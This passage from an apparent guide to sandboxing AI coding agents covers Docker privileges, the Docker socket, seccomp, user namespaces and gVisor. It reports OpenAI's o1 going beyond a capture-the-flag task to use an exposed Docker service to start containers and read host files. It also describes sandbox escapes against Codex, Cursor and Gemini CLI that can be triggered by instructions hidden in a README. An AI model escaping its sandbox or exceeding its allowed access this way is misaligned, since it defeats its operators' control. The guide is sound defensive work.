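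There is usually a narrower option. For example, a container that needs one hardware device can be given access to that device alone, and a debugger can normally start and control programs in its own container without extra privileges.

The option is less dangerous under a rootless container engine, which runs as an ordinary user. Red Hat explains that the container's processes still have no more privilege than the user who started them.

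### Powerful capabilities

Adding a single capability can be nearly as bad as privileged mode. CAP_SYS_ADMIN lets a process mount file systems, among many other things, and CAP_SYS_MODULE lets it load code into the kernel. Liu and colleagues note that in Kubernetes, a root process that breaks out of a container without a user namespace keeps its capabilities on the host.

Capabilities also determine which kernel flaws an attacker can use. Exploiting CVE-2020-14386, a flaw in the kernel's networking code, required CAP_NET_RAW, which lets a program build its own network packets. Docker grants that capability by default, although few coding tasks need it.

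Docker recommends removing every capability except those a program requires. Liu and colleagues built a tool that identifies the required capabilities from a program's source code. It cut capabilities by 55% on average across ten Kubernetes projects. An agent that runs as an ordinary user, in an image that already contains its compilers and system packages, usually needs no capabilities.

### The Docker socket

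A program with access to the Docker socket can request a new container from Docker's background service with the host's entire file system mounted inside it. Docker therefore advises that only trusted users should control the service. Mounting the socket read-only does not prevent this, because a program can still send requests through it.

Developers pass in the Docker socket so that an agent can build images or run tests that start a database in a container. Some ordinary server software also uses it. Quarkslab's *Why is Exposing the Docker Socket a Really Bad Idea* gives the example of Traefik, which routes web traffic to containers.

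Up to version 1.15, ai-jail, a sandbox for coding agents, automatically mounted the socket whenever it found one on the host. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) describes how a user reported this in July as a sandbox escape that effectively gave root access to the host. Version 1.16.0 made mounting the socket optional.

An agent that needs the full range of Docker features is best given a private Docker service instead of access to the host's. Running one inside an ordinary container usually requires privileged mode, which exposes the host, so the service belongs in a virtual machine, such as the microVMs that Docker Sandboxes uses. According to Docker, the host's containers are not visible from that service. If the agent starts a privileged container there, it gains control only of the microVM's guest system.

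If the agent only needs to build images, a rootless builder such as Buildah can build them without a service that runs as root. It may need some setup because it relies on user namespaces.

A weaker option is to put a filtering proxy between the agent and the socket to refuse dangerous requests. *SecDocker* (2021) describes one that checks the options in each request against a list. In a test, it rejected a privileged container and added no measurable delay to commands that took about half a second. Some development containers, including one that GitHub's *Docker Socket Proxy Security* documents, already use docker-socket-proxy. This proxy filters requests by type and doesn't check their contents, so if the operator allows requests that create containers, the agent can create one with the host's files mounted.

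Even a proxy that reads the contents of requests can miss a mount. Docker Desktop has a stricter mode, Enhanced Container Isolation, that is supposed to stop containers from mounting the socket. A request can specify a mount in either of two fields, and Docker Desktop's proxy checked only one. GCVE's *GHSA-3f9v-226v-2qc9* (2026) describes how a newer Docker option used the other field, which gave a container full access to the service. A proxy is a poor boundary for an agent that creates containers, though it is useful for a program that only needs to list them.

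### When Docker is reachable without the socket

Docker's service can also accept requests over a network. Docker warns that containers may be able to reach it this way even if a firewall blocks other machines.

OpenAI found such an opening during a 2024 test of its o1 model. The model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which requires breaking into a target to retrieve hidden text, but the target container had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found that it could access the Docker service on the test's host. Marchand and colleagues recount that it used the service to start containers and read protected files. It was looking for another way to finish the task, though nobody had told it to attack the host. A coding agent whose build keeps failing might do the same.

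In August 2025, CVE-2025-9074 showed that an operator could avoid every dangerous setting and still have this problem. Any Linux container in Docker Desktop could reach the Docker service over an internal network, even without a mounted socket. According to GCVE's *GHSA-4xcq-3fjf-xfqw* (2025), Enhanced Container Isolation didn't prevent this. On some Windows installations, a container could also mount the host's drive with the rights of the person running Docker Desktop. Version 4.44.3 fixed the flaw.

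### Escaping three agents' sandboxes through Docker Desktop

An agent outside any container can misuse Docker in the same way. On July 20, 2026, the security company Pillar Security published an escape that worked against the Mac sandboxes of Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, explains that all three forbade everything by default and allowed what the agent needed. They limited where the agent's own process could write, but it could still run programs and read most files. With network access on, it could also connect to Docker Desktop, which runs outside the sandbox.

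On a Mac, Docker Desktop runs its containers in a Linux virtual machine that has a channel for sharing the user's files. The agent could ask for a privileged container, and code in that container could use the channel to read and write the user's whole home folder. The sandbox did not block this because the agent's own process never wrote outside its permitted folders. In the demonstration, the container changed a shell startup file so that the calculator opened with every new terminal window. An attacker could start the attack by hiding instructions in a project's README file.

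Lisichkin sent the same finding to all three companies and got three different answers:

- **Cursor** treated it as a high-severity flaw and fixed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) gives it a severity of 7.7 out of 10 and lists Mac versions before 3.0.0 as affected.
- **OpenAI** agreed that Codex shouldn't behave this way and paid for the report. It classified the finding as informational and declined to issue a CVE number, because the escape depends on the user's configuration. By default, it said, Codex blocks connections to local sockets such as Docker's.
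- **Google's Gemini CLI team** did not consider it a bug, because its documentation already described the risks.

OpenAI has a point, since a default Codex session has no network access. But Lisichkin's demonstration changed only the general network setting, which people turn on to download packages, and few would expect that to expose their SSH keys. When a process sandbox has network access, it is safer to block the Docker socket in the sandbox's policy or quit Docker Desktop before starting the agent.

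### Writable host folders

An agent needs to edit its project, and the simplest way to allow this is to mount the developer's own copy in the container. Mounting the whole home folder also gives the agent every setting and login it might need, but it exposes the same personal files as running the agent directly on the host.

A smaller mount can still lead to an escape. Pillar's Docker finding was part of a longer investigation that also covered Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. In almost every escape described in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe. A project folder contains many such files, including Git hooks, editor tasks and build scripts.

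Mounting a project folder read-only stops the agent from changing files but not from reading them, so it can still expose an .env file. Giving the agent its own clone of the repository is usually better. Git doesn't copy hooks or untracked files into a clone, so the clone won't contain an .env file unless someone has committed it. Docker's *Architecture* describes a setup in which the agent can read the original repository but works in a private clone. Since version 0.42.0 of its command-line tool, Docker can also create a sandbox with no host folder.

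### Host process and network namespaces

A container that shares the host's process namespace can list every process on the host, which developers use to debug or monitor programs outside the container. The list includes the commands that started those programs, which sometimes contain passwords. If the container also runs in privileged mode, its code can read other processes' memory and open the host's files through /proc. To debug a program in another container, a developer can share that container's process namespace instead.

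Sharing the host's network namespace with a container makes a development server available without any port settings, but it also lets the code connect to services that accept connections only from the same machine. Publishing only the port that the developer needs instead avoids this. If the agent needs a database, both can run in containers on a private Docker network.

### How common these settings are

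The available figures come mostly from Kubernetes, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for development containers. Liu and colleagues examined 150 open-source Kubernetes projects that configure containers. Of these, 112 never mentioned capabilities and so kept the container runtime's defaults, and only 29 removed all capabilities. Keeping the defaults is more careless than dangerous, because they don't by themselves give a container control of the host.

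Evidence on privileged containers is thinner. They were among the five most common misconfigurations in an older scan of more than 10,000 clusters, published by the Cloud Security Alliance. Wiz's *Securing the Container Frontier* (2025) reports a significant drop in pods with high privileges but gives no number. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) compared early and stable versions of 73 projects and found that critical security mistakes often persisted or came back.

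Agents may also pick up bad settings from skills, which are sets of instructions they load for particular kinds of task. Snyk's *devcontainer-config* (February 2026) flagged a skill for configuring development containers that recommended using privileged mode, running without a seccomp filter and mounting the host's .ssh folder. Developers should therefore review container configurations written by agents as carefully as ones copied from a forum.

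### Reviewing one configuration

The file below is an invented example for Docker Compose, which starts containers from a written description. It includes the three settings from that skill.

```yaml
services:
  agent:
    image: agent-tools:latest
    user: root
    privileged: true
    cap_add: [SYS_ADMIN]
    security_opt: ["seccomp=unconfined"]
    pid: host
    network_mode: host
    volumes:
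      - /var/run/docker.sock:/var/run/docker.sock
      - ${HOME}:/workspace
      - ${HOME}/.ssh:/root/.ssh
```

| Line | What it gives the agent's code | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| `image` | Only the tools in the image | Keep it, and install system packages when building the image |
| `user: root` | Root inside the container, which makes most of the other lines worse | Use an ordinary user |
| `privileged` | The host's devices and every capability | Delete it |
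| `cap_add` | The power to mount file systems, even after someone deletes the line above | Drop all capabilities |
| `security_opt` | System calls that Docker normally blocks | Delete the value, which restores the default filter |
| `pid` | A view of every process on the host | Delete it |
| `network_mode` | Services meant only for the host | Publish one port |
| Docker socket | Control of the host through a new container | Delete it, and build images elsewhere |
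| Home folder | Every personal file, including shell startup files | Mount a separate clone of the project |
| .ssh folder | Keys for other servers, already exposed by the line above | Delete it, and push to the remote repository from the host |

Several lines grant the same access, so removing only `privileged`, the most notorious one, achieves little. The code could still take over the host through the socket.

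```yaml
services:
  agent:
    image: agent-tools:latest
    user: "1000:1000"
    cap_drop: [ALL]
    security_opt: ["no-new-privileges=true"]
    ports: ["127.0.0.1:3000:3000"]
    mem_limit: 8g
    pids_limit: 1000
    volumes:
      - ../project-agent:/workspace
```

The user ID should match that of the clone's owner; the first account on a Linux machine usually has ID 1000. The `no-new-privileges` setting stops programs such as `sudo` from making the agent root. The port is open only to the developer's machine, and the last two settings limit memory and the number of processes.

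When Git clones a repository on the same disk, it can save space by sharing stored files between the two copies, so an agent working in the clone could damage the original's history. Git's `--no-hardlinks` option prevents this sharing. Afterward, it is safer for the developer to fetch the agent's commits into the original repository and review them there, because running Git or an editor inside the clone could trigger something the agent has left behind.

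A single Compose file may not show a container's whole configuration, because Compose can combine several files and other tools may add settings. Docker's `inspect` command shows the running container's settings. The settings to check are privileged mode, added capabilities, host namespaces and any mount other than the clone.

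## Filtering system calls with seccomp

Docker's default seccomp filter, which the corrected Compose file leaves on, blocks some system calls so that code in the container can't reach some parts of the host's kernel. It has stopped several kernel exploits but failed to stop others, including Copy Fail.

### How a filter decides

When runc starts a container, it gives the kernel a small program, the filter. The kernel runs the filter at the start of every system call from the container. The filter receives the call's number, the processor architecture and up to six argument values, which the calling process has placed in the processor's registers. It then returns one of these results:

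- **Allow:** the kernel carries out the call.
- **Refuse:** the call returns an error code, and the kernel runs none of the code behind it.
- **Kill:** the kernel ends the process.

Child processes inherit the filter, and even root in the container can't remove it.

Operators write the rules as a JSON profile. Cormack, in *Seccomp What Can It Do For You*, describes how Docker passes them to a library, libseccomp, which generates the filter. This rule lets a program open an IPv4 network socket:

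```json
{
  "names": ["socket"],
  "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
  "args": [{ "index": 0, "value": 2, "op": "SCMP_CMP_EQ" }]
}
```

The first argument of `socket`, at index 0, is the address family, a number that identifies the kind of connection. The number is 2 for IPv4 and 38 for the kernel's encryption service, which Copy Fail exploited.

### What the filter can't see

Some arguments don't fit in a register. To open a file, a process stores the file's name in memory and passes a pointer, which is the address of that memory. The filter can check the address but can't read the name stored there, so it can't block access to the SSH key without blocking every attempt to open a file. Even if the filter could read the name, another thread could change it after the check.

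The same limit affects `clone3`, a newer call for starting processes. Its options, including any request for a new namespace, are stored in memory, whereas the older `clone` passes them in a register. In 2021 Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, made the filter reject `clone3` with the error for an unsupported call. Programs then fall back to `clone`, whose options the filter can check.

### Docker's default profile

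Docker's profile is an allowlist, so it also blocks new system calls until someone allows them. Docker's documentation still says the profile blocks "around 44" calls, a figure that dates back at least to the time of Ubuntu 15.10. The current page lists 55 significant blocked calls and says the list is incomplete. Some of the 55 are only partly blocked, and one, `socketcall`, is allowed again. The exact number also depends on the kernel version, the processor and the container's capabilities, according to the package documentation on pkg.go.dev.

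Many of the blocked calls, such as those that load kernel modules or set the clock, also need a capability that Docker withholds, so the filter is a second layer of protection against them. The filter matters more for calls that the kernel would otherwise accept from an ordinary user, such as those that create a user namespace or add a key to the kernel's keyring, which namespaces don't separate between containers. It also blocks io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, because past container escapes have used it.

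Several things turn the filter off or weaken it:

- Privileged mode and the `seccomp=unconfined` option both remove it.
- Kubernetes doesn't apply a filter unless the pod or the cluster's settings ask for one. The usual setting is `RuntimeDefault`.
- Adding a capability, such as CAP_SYS_ADMIN, makes Docker's filter allow the related calls.

Bugs have also disabled seccomp. Docker says that before version 29.6.1, released in June 2026, a crafted build request could disable seccomp and AppArmor for a build container. The request had to come from a custom frontend, a program that interprets a Dockerfile. A Dockerfile can name its own frontend, so the flaw matters if an agent writes Dockerfiles. In 2023, Kubernetes announced CVE-2023-2431, a flaw that let pods bypass the seccomp filter. OffSeq's *GCP-2026-061* describes another, in which a crafted image of a saved container could start processes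 with no filter while the status report still showed the requested settings.

### Its record against known exploits

The table covers Docker's default profile at the time of each exploit, in a container with no added capabilities. CVE-2022-3910 is included as an example of a larger group of io_uring flaws. STAR Labs' *A new method for container escape using file-based DirtyCred* (2023) describes using CVE-2022-3910 to escape a container.

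| Exploit | Did the default profile at the time block it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-0185, a flaw in how the kernel reads mount options | Yes | The attacker needed CAP_SYS_ADMIN in a new user namespace, and the profile blocked creating one |
| Dirty Pipe, 2022 | No | It used common calls such as `splice`, which the profile allowed |
| CVE-2022-3910 in io_uring | No | The profile allowed io_uring until Docker 25, released in January 2024 |
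| Copy Fail, April 2026 | No | The profile allowed encryption sockets |
| Dirty Frag's IPsec flaw, May 2026 | Yes | The attacker had to create a namespace |
| Dirty Frag's RxRPC flaw, May 2026 | Probably | The profile allowed the socket but blocked a call for registering a key |

Accounts of Dirty Frag conflict. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* report that containers with the `RuntimeDefault` filter can't make the call that the IPsec attack needs, so they are safe unless someone has granted them CAP_NET_ADMIN, the power to configure networking. Edera's *Dirty Frag* says a pod "with default seccomp" on Amazon's Kubernetes service is exposed to both flaws. Both can be right if Edera means Kubernetes' own default, which is no filter. (Edera sells microVM isolation.)

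According to Moby's *Releases*, the Docker profile published a week before Dirty Frag allowed RxRPC sockets, although Clark (2026), in *Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500)*, writes that it already blocked them. The profile blocked only address families 38 and 40, and RxRPC is 33. But Clark also explains that the attack on the RxRPC flaw has to register a key with `add_key`, which the profile does block, so the filter should have stopped the published exploit. Google still lists its Ubuntu machines as vulnerable to this flaw and doesn't mention the filter as a defense.

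Between April 28 and May 14, 2026, Google published six bulletins about kernel flaws in its Kubernetes service. Autopilot, the version in which Google manages the machines, applies the filter by default, and only Copy Fail affected it in that configuration. In four of the other five bulletins, Google credits the filter or warns that turning it off or granting CAP_NET_ADMIN could expose the cluster. The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-46300, didn't affect the operating system Google makes for these machines. The sample is small, and it doesn't separate the filter's effect from the effect of withholding CAP_NET_ADMIN.

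The filter is most effective against exploits that need an unusual kernel feature. However, Dirty Pipe, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag all use `splice` or a related call to pass the kernel a cached page of a file, as Edera explains. Ordinary programs use `splice` to copy data quickly, so a general-purpose profile can't easily block it. Such a profile can stop these attacks only if it blocks one of their other steps.

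### Docker's two attempts to block Copy Fail

Encryption sockets looked easy to block because disk encryption, OpenSSH and standard builds of OpenSSL work without them, as SecWest's *Copy Fail Mitigation* notes. On April 30, 2026, the day after Theori disclosed Copy Fail, Moby changed the profile's rule for `socket` to exclude them (address family 38).

This left another way to open a socket through `socketcall`, an older system call that combines all the socket operations for 32-bit programs. The calling program stores the operation's arguments, including the address family, in memory and passes a pointer to them, so the filter can't tell an encryption socket from an ordinary one. Removing 32-bit software from the container doesn't help, because a 64-bit process can switch to 32-bit mode and make the call. Docker (2026) therefore blocked `socketcall` completely in version 29.4.2, released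 on May 1.

When a profile allows `socket`, libseccomp automatically allows the equivalent `socketcall` too, so Moby needed an explicit rule to block `socketcall`. That rule had to use a different error code from the profile's default, because runc skips rules that match the default action and would not have passed it to libseccomp.

The block then broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Every 32-bit x86 program written in Go uses `socketcall`, as do programs built with older versions of the standard C library. Docker had assumed that only very old programs still needed it, because Linux had offered 32-bit programs separate socket calls since version 4.3. SteamCMD, a tool for installing game servers, and some Windows programs running under Wine stopped working. Docker offered affected users a profile that allowed `socketcall` again, but warned that containers using the profile could still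 exploit Copy Fail.

Docker 29.4.3, released on May 6, allowed `socketcall` for everyone and moved the main block to AppArmor and SELinux. These modules check the request when the kernel creates the socket. By then the kernel has read the address family from memory, so the check works whichever call the program used. Docker kept the seccomp rule for `socket` as an additional layer.

The closing section of Docker's post shows that some hosts running 29.4.3 or later are still exposed, although the post says elsewhere that none are. On a host without AppArmor or SELinux, `socketcall` remains unblocked. On Fedora and Red Hat systems, which use SELinux, the protection works only if Docker's service runs with the `selinux-enabled` option, which is off by default. Users of those systems needed to turn the option on or install a fixed kernel.

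The changes to Docker were still useful because they required only a restart of Docker's service. Many administrators tried to disable the vulnerable kernel module instead. According to SecWest, the module is built into Red Hat's kernels, so the usual commands reported success but changed nothing. Disabling it there requires setting a boot option and restarting the machine.

Docker had run into the `socketcall` problem years earlier. For a while, its profile allowed only five address families: local sockets, IPv4, IPv6, netlink (which programs use to ask the kernel about network settings) and raw packets. Cormack withdrew the list in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"* because programs could get around it through `socketcall`. An attacker could have bypassed it the same way in 2026, but the list would at least have blocked Copy Fail's published script,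 which opened its socket directly.

The idea of restricting socket families came up again after Dirty Frag. In a reply on a security mailing list, Shepherd (2026) quotes Greg Dahlman's view that most people would use only those same five families. Dahlman suggested a system-wide list of permitted families. Docker 29.10.0, released on November 16, blocks obsolete socket families through both AppArmor and seccomp.

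### Tailored profiles

A tailored profile allows only the system calls that one program needs. The operator records the calls the program makes during a normal run, permits those and refuses the rest. This suits programs that do the same work every day. gVisor's Sentry, for example, runs under its own strict filter.

A coding agent's next command is much harder to predict. A recording of one session's system calls covers only the programs the agent ran then, such as a compiler and tests. In the next session, the agent may install a debugger or start a browser to test a web page, and either can need calls that weren't recorded. A profile that blocks much more than Docker's will probably interrupt ordinary work.

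People also write custom profiles to allow more system calls. F30, a GitHub user, published a version of Docker's profile with the extra calls needed to build images inside a container. In osmith's *seccomp_profile*, a developer copied all 850 lines of Docker's profile into a project to allow io_uring again. Such copies don't receive Docker's later changes, so one made before April 30, 2026, still allows encryption sockets, even on a fully updated Docker.

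A custom profile replaces Docker's default instead of adding to it. SecWest's sample profile blocks encryption sockets and allows everything else. Used alone, it would let the container make all the calls that Docker normally blocks, so SecWest advises adding its rule to a copy of the default profile.

For an agent, it makes more sense to start from Docker's current profile and remove a few features that coding seldom needs. The operator can limit `socket` to local connections, IPv4, IPv6 and netlink. To stop programs from bypassing this limit through `socketcall`, Cormack recommends blocking all 32-bit system calls, which the operator can do by deleting the 32-bit entries from the profile's list of architectures. 32-bit programs then won't run, but few projects depend on them. Whenever a Docker update changes the profile, the operator should repeat the edits on a fresh copy.

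### When a profile is too strict

A blocked call rarely produces a message that mentions seccomp. The user sees whatever the program prints for the error code it received:

| Message | What the filter probably did |
|---|---|
| "Operation not permitted" | Refused the call with Docker's usual error |
| "Function not implemented" | Answered as if the kernel lacked the call |
| "Address family not supported by protocol" | Refused that kind of socket with a more specific error |
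| "Bad system call" | Killed the process |

The first message is the most confusing, because a missing capability or an AppArmor rule can produce it too. In *io_uring is blocked by the default seccomp profile*, a user reported seeing only "operation not permitted" when a program tried to start io_uring under Docker 25. An agent that gets this message may waste time trying `sudo` or changing file permissions, neither of which changes the filter.

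The error code also affects whether the program keeps working. Many programs try a newer call first and switch to an older one if the error is "not implemented", but they may stop if it is "not permitted". SecWest's rule returns the error for an unsupported address family so that programs that only check for encryption sockets continue without them.

To find the cause, the operator can run the failing command under `strace`, which lists each system call and its result. The operator can also run a trusted copy of the program with `seccomp=unconfined`, in a throwaway container that holds no secrets or agent-written code. If the program works there and fails under the normal profile, the filter is the cause. After checking why Docker blocks the call, the operator can allow that one call and leave the rest of the filter on.

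## User namespaces and rootless containers

Seccomp and dropped capabilities limit what root in a container can do, but the host kernel still treats that user as root. An attacker who breaks out of an ordinary container is therefore root on the host (Kubernetes, 2026). A user namespace gives the container its own user IDs, so its root user can be a different user on the host.

### How the mapping works

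Linux identifies users by number, and root is number 0. A user namespace has a table that translates the numbers inside into numbers outside. Suppose it maps 65,536 users, starting at 100,000:

| User in the container | Number inside | Number on the host |
|---|---|---|
| root | 0 | 100,000 |
| An ordinary user | 1,000 | 101,000 |
| The last user in the table | 65,535 | 165,535 |

If root in the container tries to open the host's password hash file, the kernel compares user 100,000 with the file's owner, user 0, and refuses access. No account on the host has the number 100,000, so container root owns nothing there except files the container created. Inside the container, it can still install packages and change file owners.

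User namespaces also limit capabilities. According to Kubernetes' *User Namespaces*, CAP_SYS_MODULE has no effect in a user namespace, so the code can't load kernel modules, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN applies only inside the namespace.

Kubernetes (2025) demonstrates that the mapping stops escapes through CVE-2024-21626, the runc flaw that left a host folder open, and CVE-2022-0492, a cgroups flaw. A process that does escape can still read any host file that every user can read.

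### Remapped Docker, rootless containers and Kubernetes

Docker offers this mapping in two forms. The first is the `userns-remap` setting, which changes the host user IDs of the containers' processes but leaves the Docker daemon and runc running as root. The Docker socket remains as dangerous as before, because a program that controls the daemon can request a container without the mapping. Docker also uses one range of host IDs for all its containers, so root in one container has the same host user ID as root in another.

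In the second form, rootless Docker, the service and the runtime run as an ordinary user too. Podman, a similar container tool, works this way whenever an ordinary user starts it, and needs no background service. In either case, an attacker who exploits a runtime bug gets that user's rights instead of root's.

Rootless tools normally map the container's root to the account that started the container, not to an unused user ID. If a developer starts the container from her own account, code that escapes as the container's root can read her SSH keys. Using a separate account with no files of its own avoids this.

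The numbering also affects shared folders. In the corrected Compose file, the agent runs as user 1000, who owns the clone of the project. In a typical rootless setup, root in the container is user 1000 on the host, and the container's other users get host numbers starting at 100,000. User 1000 in the container therefore becomes user 100,999 on the host and can't write to the clone. The agent then has to run as root in the container, which is much less risky than under ordinary Docker. Podman's `keep-id` option avoids the problem by keeping the developer's number the same in the container and on the host.

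Kubernetes made user namespaces a stable feature in version 1.36, released in April 2026, ten years after the first proposal. A pod gets one only if its spec sets `hostUsers: false`. Kubernetes assigns the pod a range of user and group IDs that no other pod on the machine shares. Early versions had to change the owner of every file in an attached volume, which was slow for large volumes. Now the kernel translates file owners through the volume's mount and leaves the files on disk unchanged.

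In practice, giving a Kubernetes pod its own user namespace requires Linux 6.3 or later, containerd 2.0 or CRI-O 1.25 as the container software, and runc 1.2 or crun 1.9 beneath it. Such a pod can't share the host's network or process namespace, use a raw disk, or mount an NFS network drive. *KEP-5607* proposes lifting the restriction on host networking.

| Setup | Who the container's root is on the host | Who runs the runtime | Must ordinary users be able to create namespaces? |
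|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's default | root | root | No |
| Docker with remapping | An unused number | root | No |
| Rootless Docker or Podman | The account that started the container | The same account | Yes |
| Kubernetes with `hostUsers: false` | An unused number, different for each pod | root | No |

### What a new namespace exposes

Since Linux 3.8, released in 2013, ordinary users have been able to create user namespaces without root privileges. The process that creates one receives every capability inside it. It can then create a network namespace and set up interfaces and firewall rules there. Those rules affect only its own network, but the host's kernel runs the code that processes them, much of which only root could reach before 2013. A bug in that code can give the process control of the whole machine.

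manizada's *OVSwrap (CVE-2026-64531)*, published in July 2026, describes such a bug in Open vSwitch, a virtual network switch built into Linux. The kernel stored the length of a list of instructions in a field that was too small, so a very long list appeared short, and the kernel later read the attacker's data as instructions. An ordinary user could exploit this to become root, but only with CAP_NET_ADMIN, which a new user namespace provides. The exploit worked on default installations of Debian 12 and 13, Fedora 42 to 44, Arch Linux and many others. STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) describes an exploit for a bug in the kernel's network traffic controls. That exploit also needs a user namespace to get CAP_NET_ADMIN.

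The best-known figure for the share of kernel exploits that depend on user namespaces is 44%, an old number that Canonical, the company that develops Ubuntu, attributed to Google in 2023. Google pays researchers for working kernel exploits, so its collection favors bugs that can win a reward. Google (2023) reports that 60% of the past year's submissions exploited io_uring, which programs can use without a user namespace.

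Google's rewards suggest that exploits are harder to build without unprivileged user namespaces. Under the rules of kernelCTF, the current form of the program, Google pays a base reward of $21,337 for one target and adds $20,000 if the exploit works without these namespaces. For another target, an exploit that uses user namespaces or io_uring earns half as much as one that uses neither. These amounts come from the rules for Linux 6.1 and 6.6 and may have changed.

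A newer experiment, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), gave AI agents 193 known kernel vulnerabilities to exploit. Across seven models, the agents succeeded 36 times without the usual defenses, which restrict user namespaces and randomize the kernel's position in memory. When the researchers repeated the successful attempts with both defenses on, 12 still worked. The researchers didn't test the defenses separately, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

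Restricting user namespaces therefore blocks many kernel exploits but leaves plenty, including Copy Fail, which never needed one.

Edera's *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary* argues that user namespaces trade "UID isolation for kernel attack surface" (a UID is a user's numeric ID). This is true of code that can create a namespace, but it applies less to a container that the runtime has placed in one. The runtime withholds most capabilities, and Docker's seccomp filter stops the code from creating another namespace in which it would have them all.

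Operators can lose that advantage by granting capabilities back. Kubernetes presents CAP_NET_ADMIN in a user namespace as a way to run programs that previously needed a fully privileged container. That capability also lets the code reach the Open vSwitch bug, and turning off unprivileged user namespaces on the host doesn't prevent this, since the container already has the capability. When publishing the flaw, manizada had not checked whether this route allows a full container escape. For pods with user namespaces, Kubernetes also stops enforcing some of its rules against running as root, which is reasonable for file access but doesn't protect the kernel.

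### Ubuntu's restriction and its bypasses

Ubuntu and Debian have long had a switch that stops ordinary users from creating user namespaces. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* describes the switch as suitable only for emergencies, because it breaks desktop environments, container runtimes and Flatpak, a system for installing desktop programs.

Ubuntu 23.10 introduced a narrower restriction, and Ubuntu 24.04 turned it on by default. A program can still create a user namespace, but AppArmor denies it any extra powers there unless the program has a profile that permits them. Ubuntu supplies such profiles for programs that legitimately need them, including browsers.

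In March 2025, Qualys' *Three bypasses of Ubuntu's unprivileged user namespace restrictions* showed that an attacker could borrow one of those profiles:

- A standard AppArmor tool, aa-exec, let any user start a program under another program's profile.
- BusyBox, which Ubuntu installs by default, had a permissive profile and includes a shell that runs whatever the user types.
- An attacker could make the desktop's file manager load a small library, which then started a shell under the file manager's profile.

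The bypasses restore the access to kernel code that most other distributions give every user, as Qualys acknowledges. They don't give anyone root on the host. Ubuntu doesn't count them as vulnerabilities and argues that imperfect protection is better than none. One setting blocks the first bypass, and removing BusyBox's profile blocks the second. However, the container manager LXD turns the whole restriction off while it runs.

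Ubuntu had known about the first bypass since at least October 2023 but left that setting off. The bypass still mattered in July 2026, when Openwall (2026) listed Ubuntu 24.04 as exploitable through aa-exec in the table of tested systems it published with the Open vSwitch flaw. Ubuntu 26.04's default policy blocked the exploit.

Qualys' *CrackArmor* (2026) describes nine bugs in AppArmor, one of which let an ordinary user load new AppArmor profiles by tricking a privileged program into writing them. Qualys used this bug to give a harmless utility permission to create user namespaces with full capabilities, even with the 2025 bypasses closed. The attacker had to enter the current account's password in the demonstration, and an agent running in a developer's account normally doesn't know it. Ubuntu's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* lists the patches.

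Bubblewrap and rootless containers both depend on user namespaces, which these measures restrict. An administrator who disables user namespaces to protect the kernel can therefore leave a coding agent with no sandbox, because Claude Code by default keeps running when its sandbox is unavailable.

### Copy Fail against rootless Podman

The GNOME project, which makes a Linux desktop, runs its automated build jobs in rootless Podman containers. *CVE-2026-31431* (dragonsreach.it, May 2026) describes how someone who helps run the build machines tested Copy Fail against this design. The test used a virtual machine set up like the build machines, with a vulnerable Fedora kernel. The seccomp filter was off because it would have interfered with tracing the attack.

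Inside the container, the published attack script changed the cached copy of `su` and opened a root shell. But the mapping table showed that this root was user 1000 on the host, an account created only to run Podman. A program started from the container appeared on the host under that account. The attacker had no permission to read the host's password hashes or change its system files.

The mapping did not stop the write to the page cache. A day later, the post's author added a warning that containers built on the same image layers still shared cached pages, so a malicious build job could alter a program that another job would run. The author thought this attack would be much harder than running the published script, partly because the attacker would need to find a suitable program that runs as root. Im's payment service example shows that an ordinary Python library can be enough.

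A commenter on Hacker News objected that a folder mounted read-only is no longer read-only if code can change its cached pages. Operators often share compilers or reference files with agents through read-only mounts. If an agent's code changed the cached pages, host programs that use the same files would read the altered version.

The post goes too far in concluding that flaws like Copy Fail can't be used to escape such a container. The test covered only the published script, not the attack on the host's copy of runc that Im published two weeks later. The same kind of attack may work on a rootless host if root also runs a program whose file the container can read. GNOME was already considering moving to microVMs that last for a single job.

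### Who should be able to create a namespace

The tool that builds the sandbox should be able to create user namespaces, and the code inside should not. How to arrange this depends on the tool:

- **Docker with remapping, or Kubernetes:** The runtime is root, so on a server the operator can stop ordinary users from creating namespaces and keep the mapping. Some hardening guides instead set the maximum number of user namespaces to zero, which stops root as well and breaks both.
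- **Bubblewrap on Ubuntu:** The AppArmor project has a profile that lets bubblewrap use its powers while it builds the sandbox and removes them from the programs it starts. This is better than turning off Ubuntu's restriction for every program.
- **Rootless Docker or Podman:** The account that starts the containers needs the feature, so the denial has to come from the seccomp filter inside. Docker's default filter provides it unless someone adds CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Podman has its own default filter, so the operator should check that an attempt to create a user namespace inside the container fails.

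Bubblewrap can also enforce the denial itself, with an option named `--disable-userns`.

Some development tools stop working under this rule. Chromium uses user namespaces for its own sandbox, so browser tests may fail until someone turns that sandbox off. A malicious web page that exploits the browser can then do more inside the container, which is acceptable only if the container holds nothing the page shouldn't reach. An agent's built-in bubblewrap sandbox won't start inside the container either, so the container alone has to restrict the agent's commands. Rootless image builders such as Buildah usually fail too, as do tests that start their own containers. Moving that work to a virtual machine is safer than relaxing the rule, because user namespaces in a virtual machine expose the guest's kernel instead of the host's.

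## gVisor: a second kernel in user space

Seccomp, dropped capabilities and user namespaces all limit what code in a container can do, but the host's kernel still carries out every system call they allow. gVisor puts another kernel between the code and the host's kernel. Google released gVisor as open source in 2018, and in October 2026 its developers announced that they were donating it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation.

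gVisor provides a container runtime called runsc that replaces runc, so Docker and Kubernetes can run their usual images in it. It runs only on Linux, so on a Mac it needs a Linux virtual machine.

### The Sentry, the Gofer and the platform

Each sandbox has its own Sentry. gVisor's developers wrote the Sentry's process and memory management, file systems and network code from scratch in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors found in kernels written in C.

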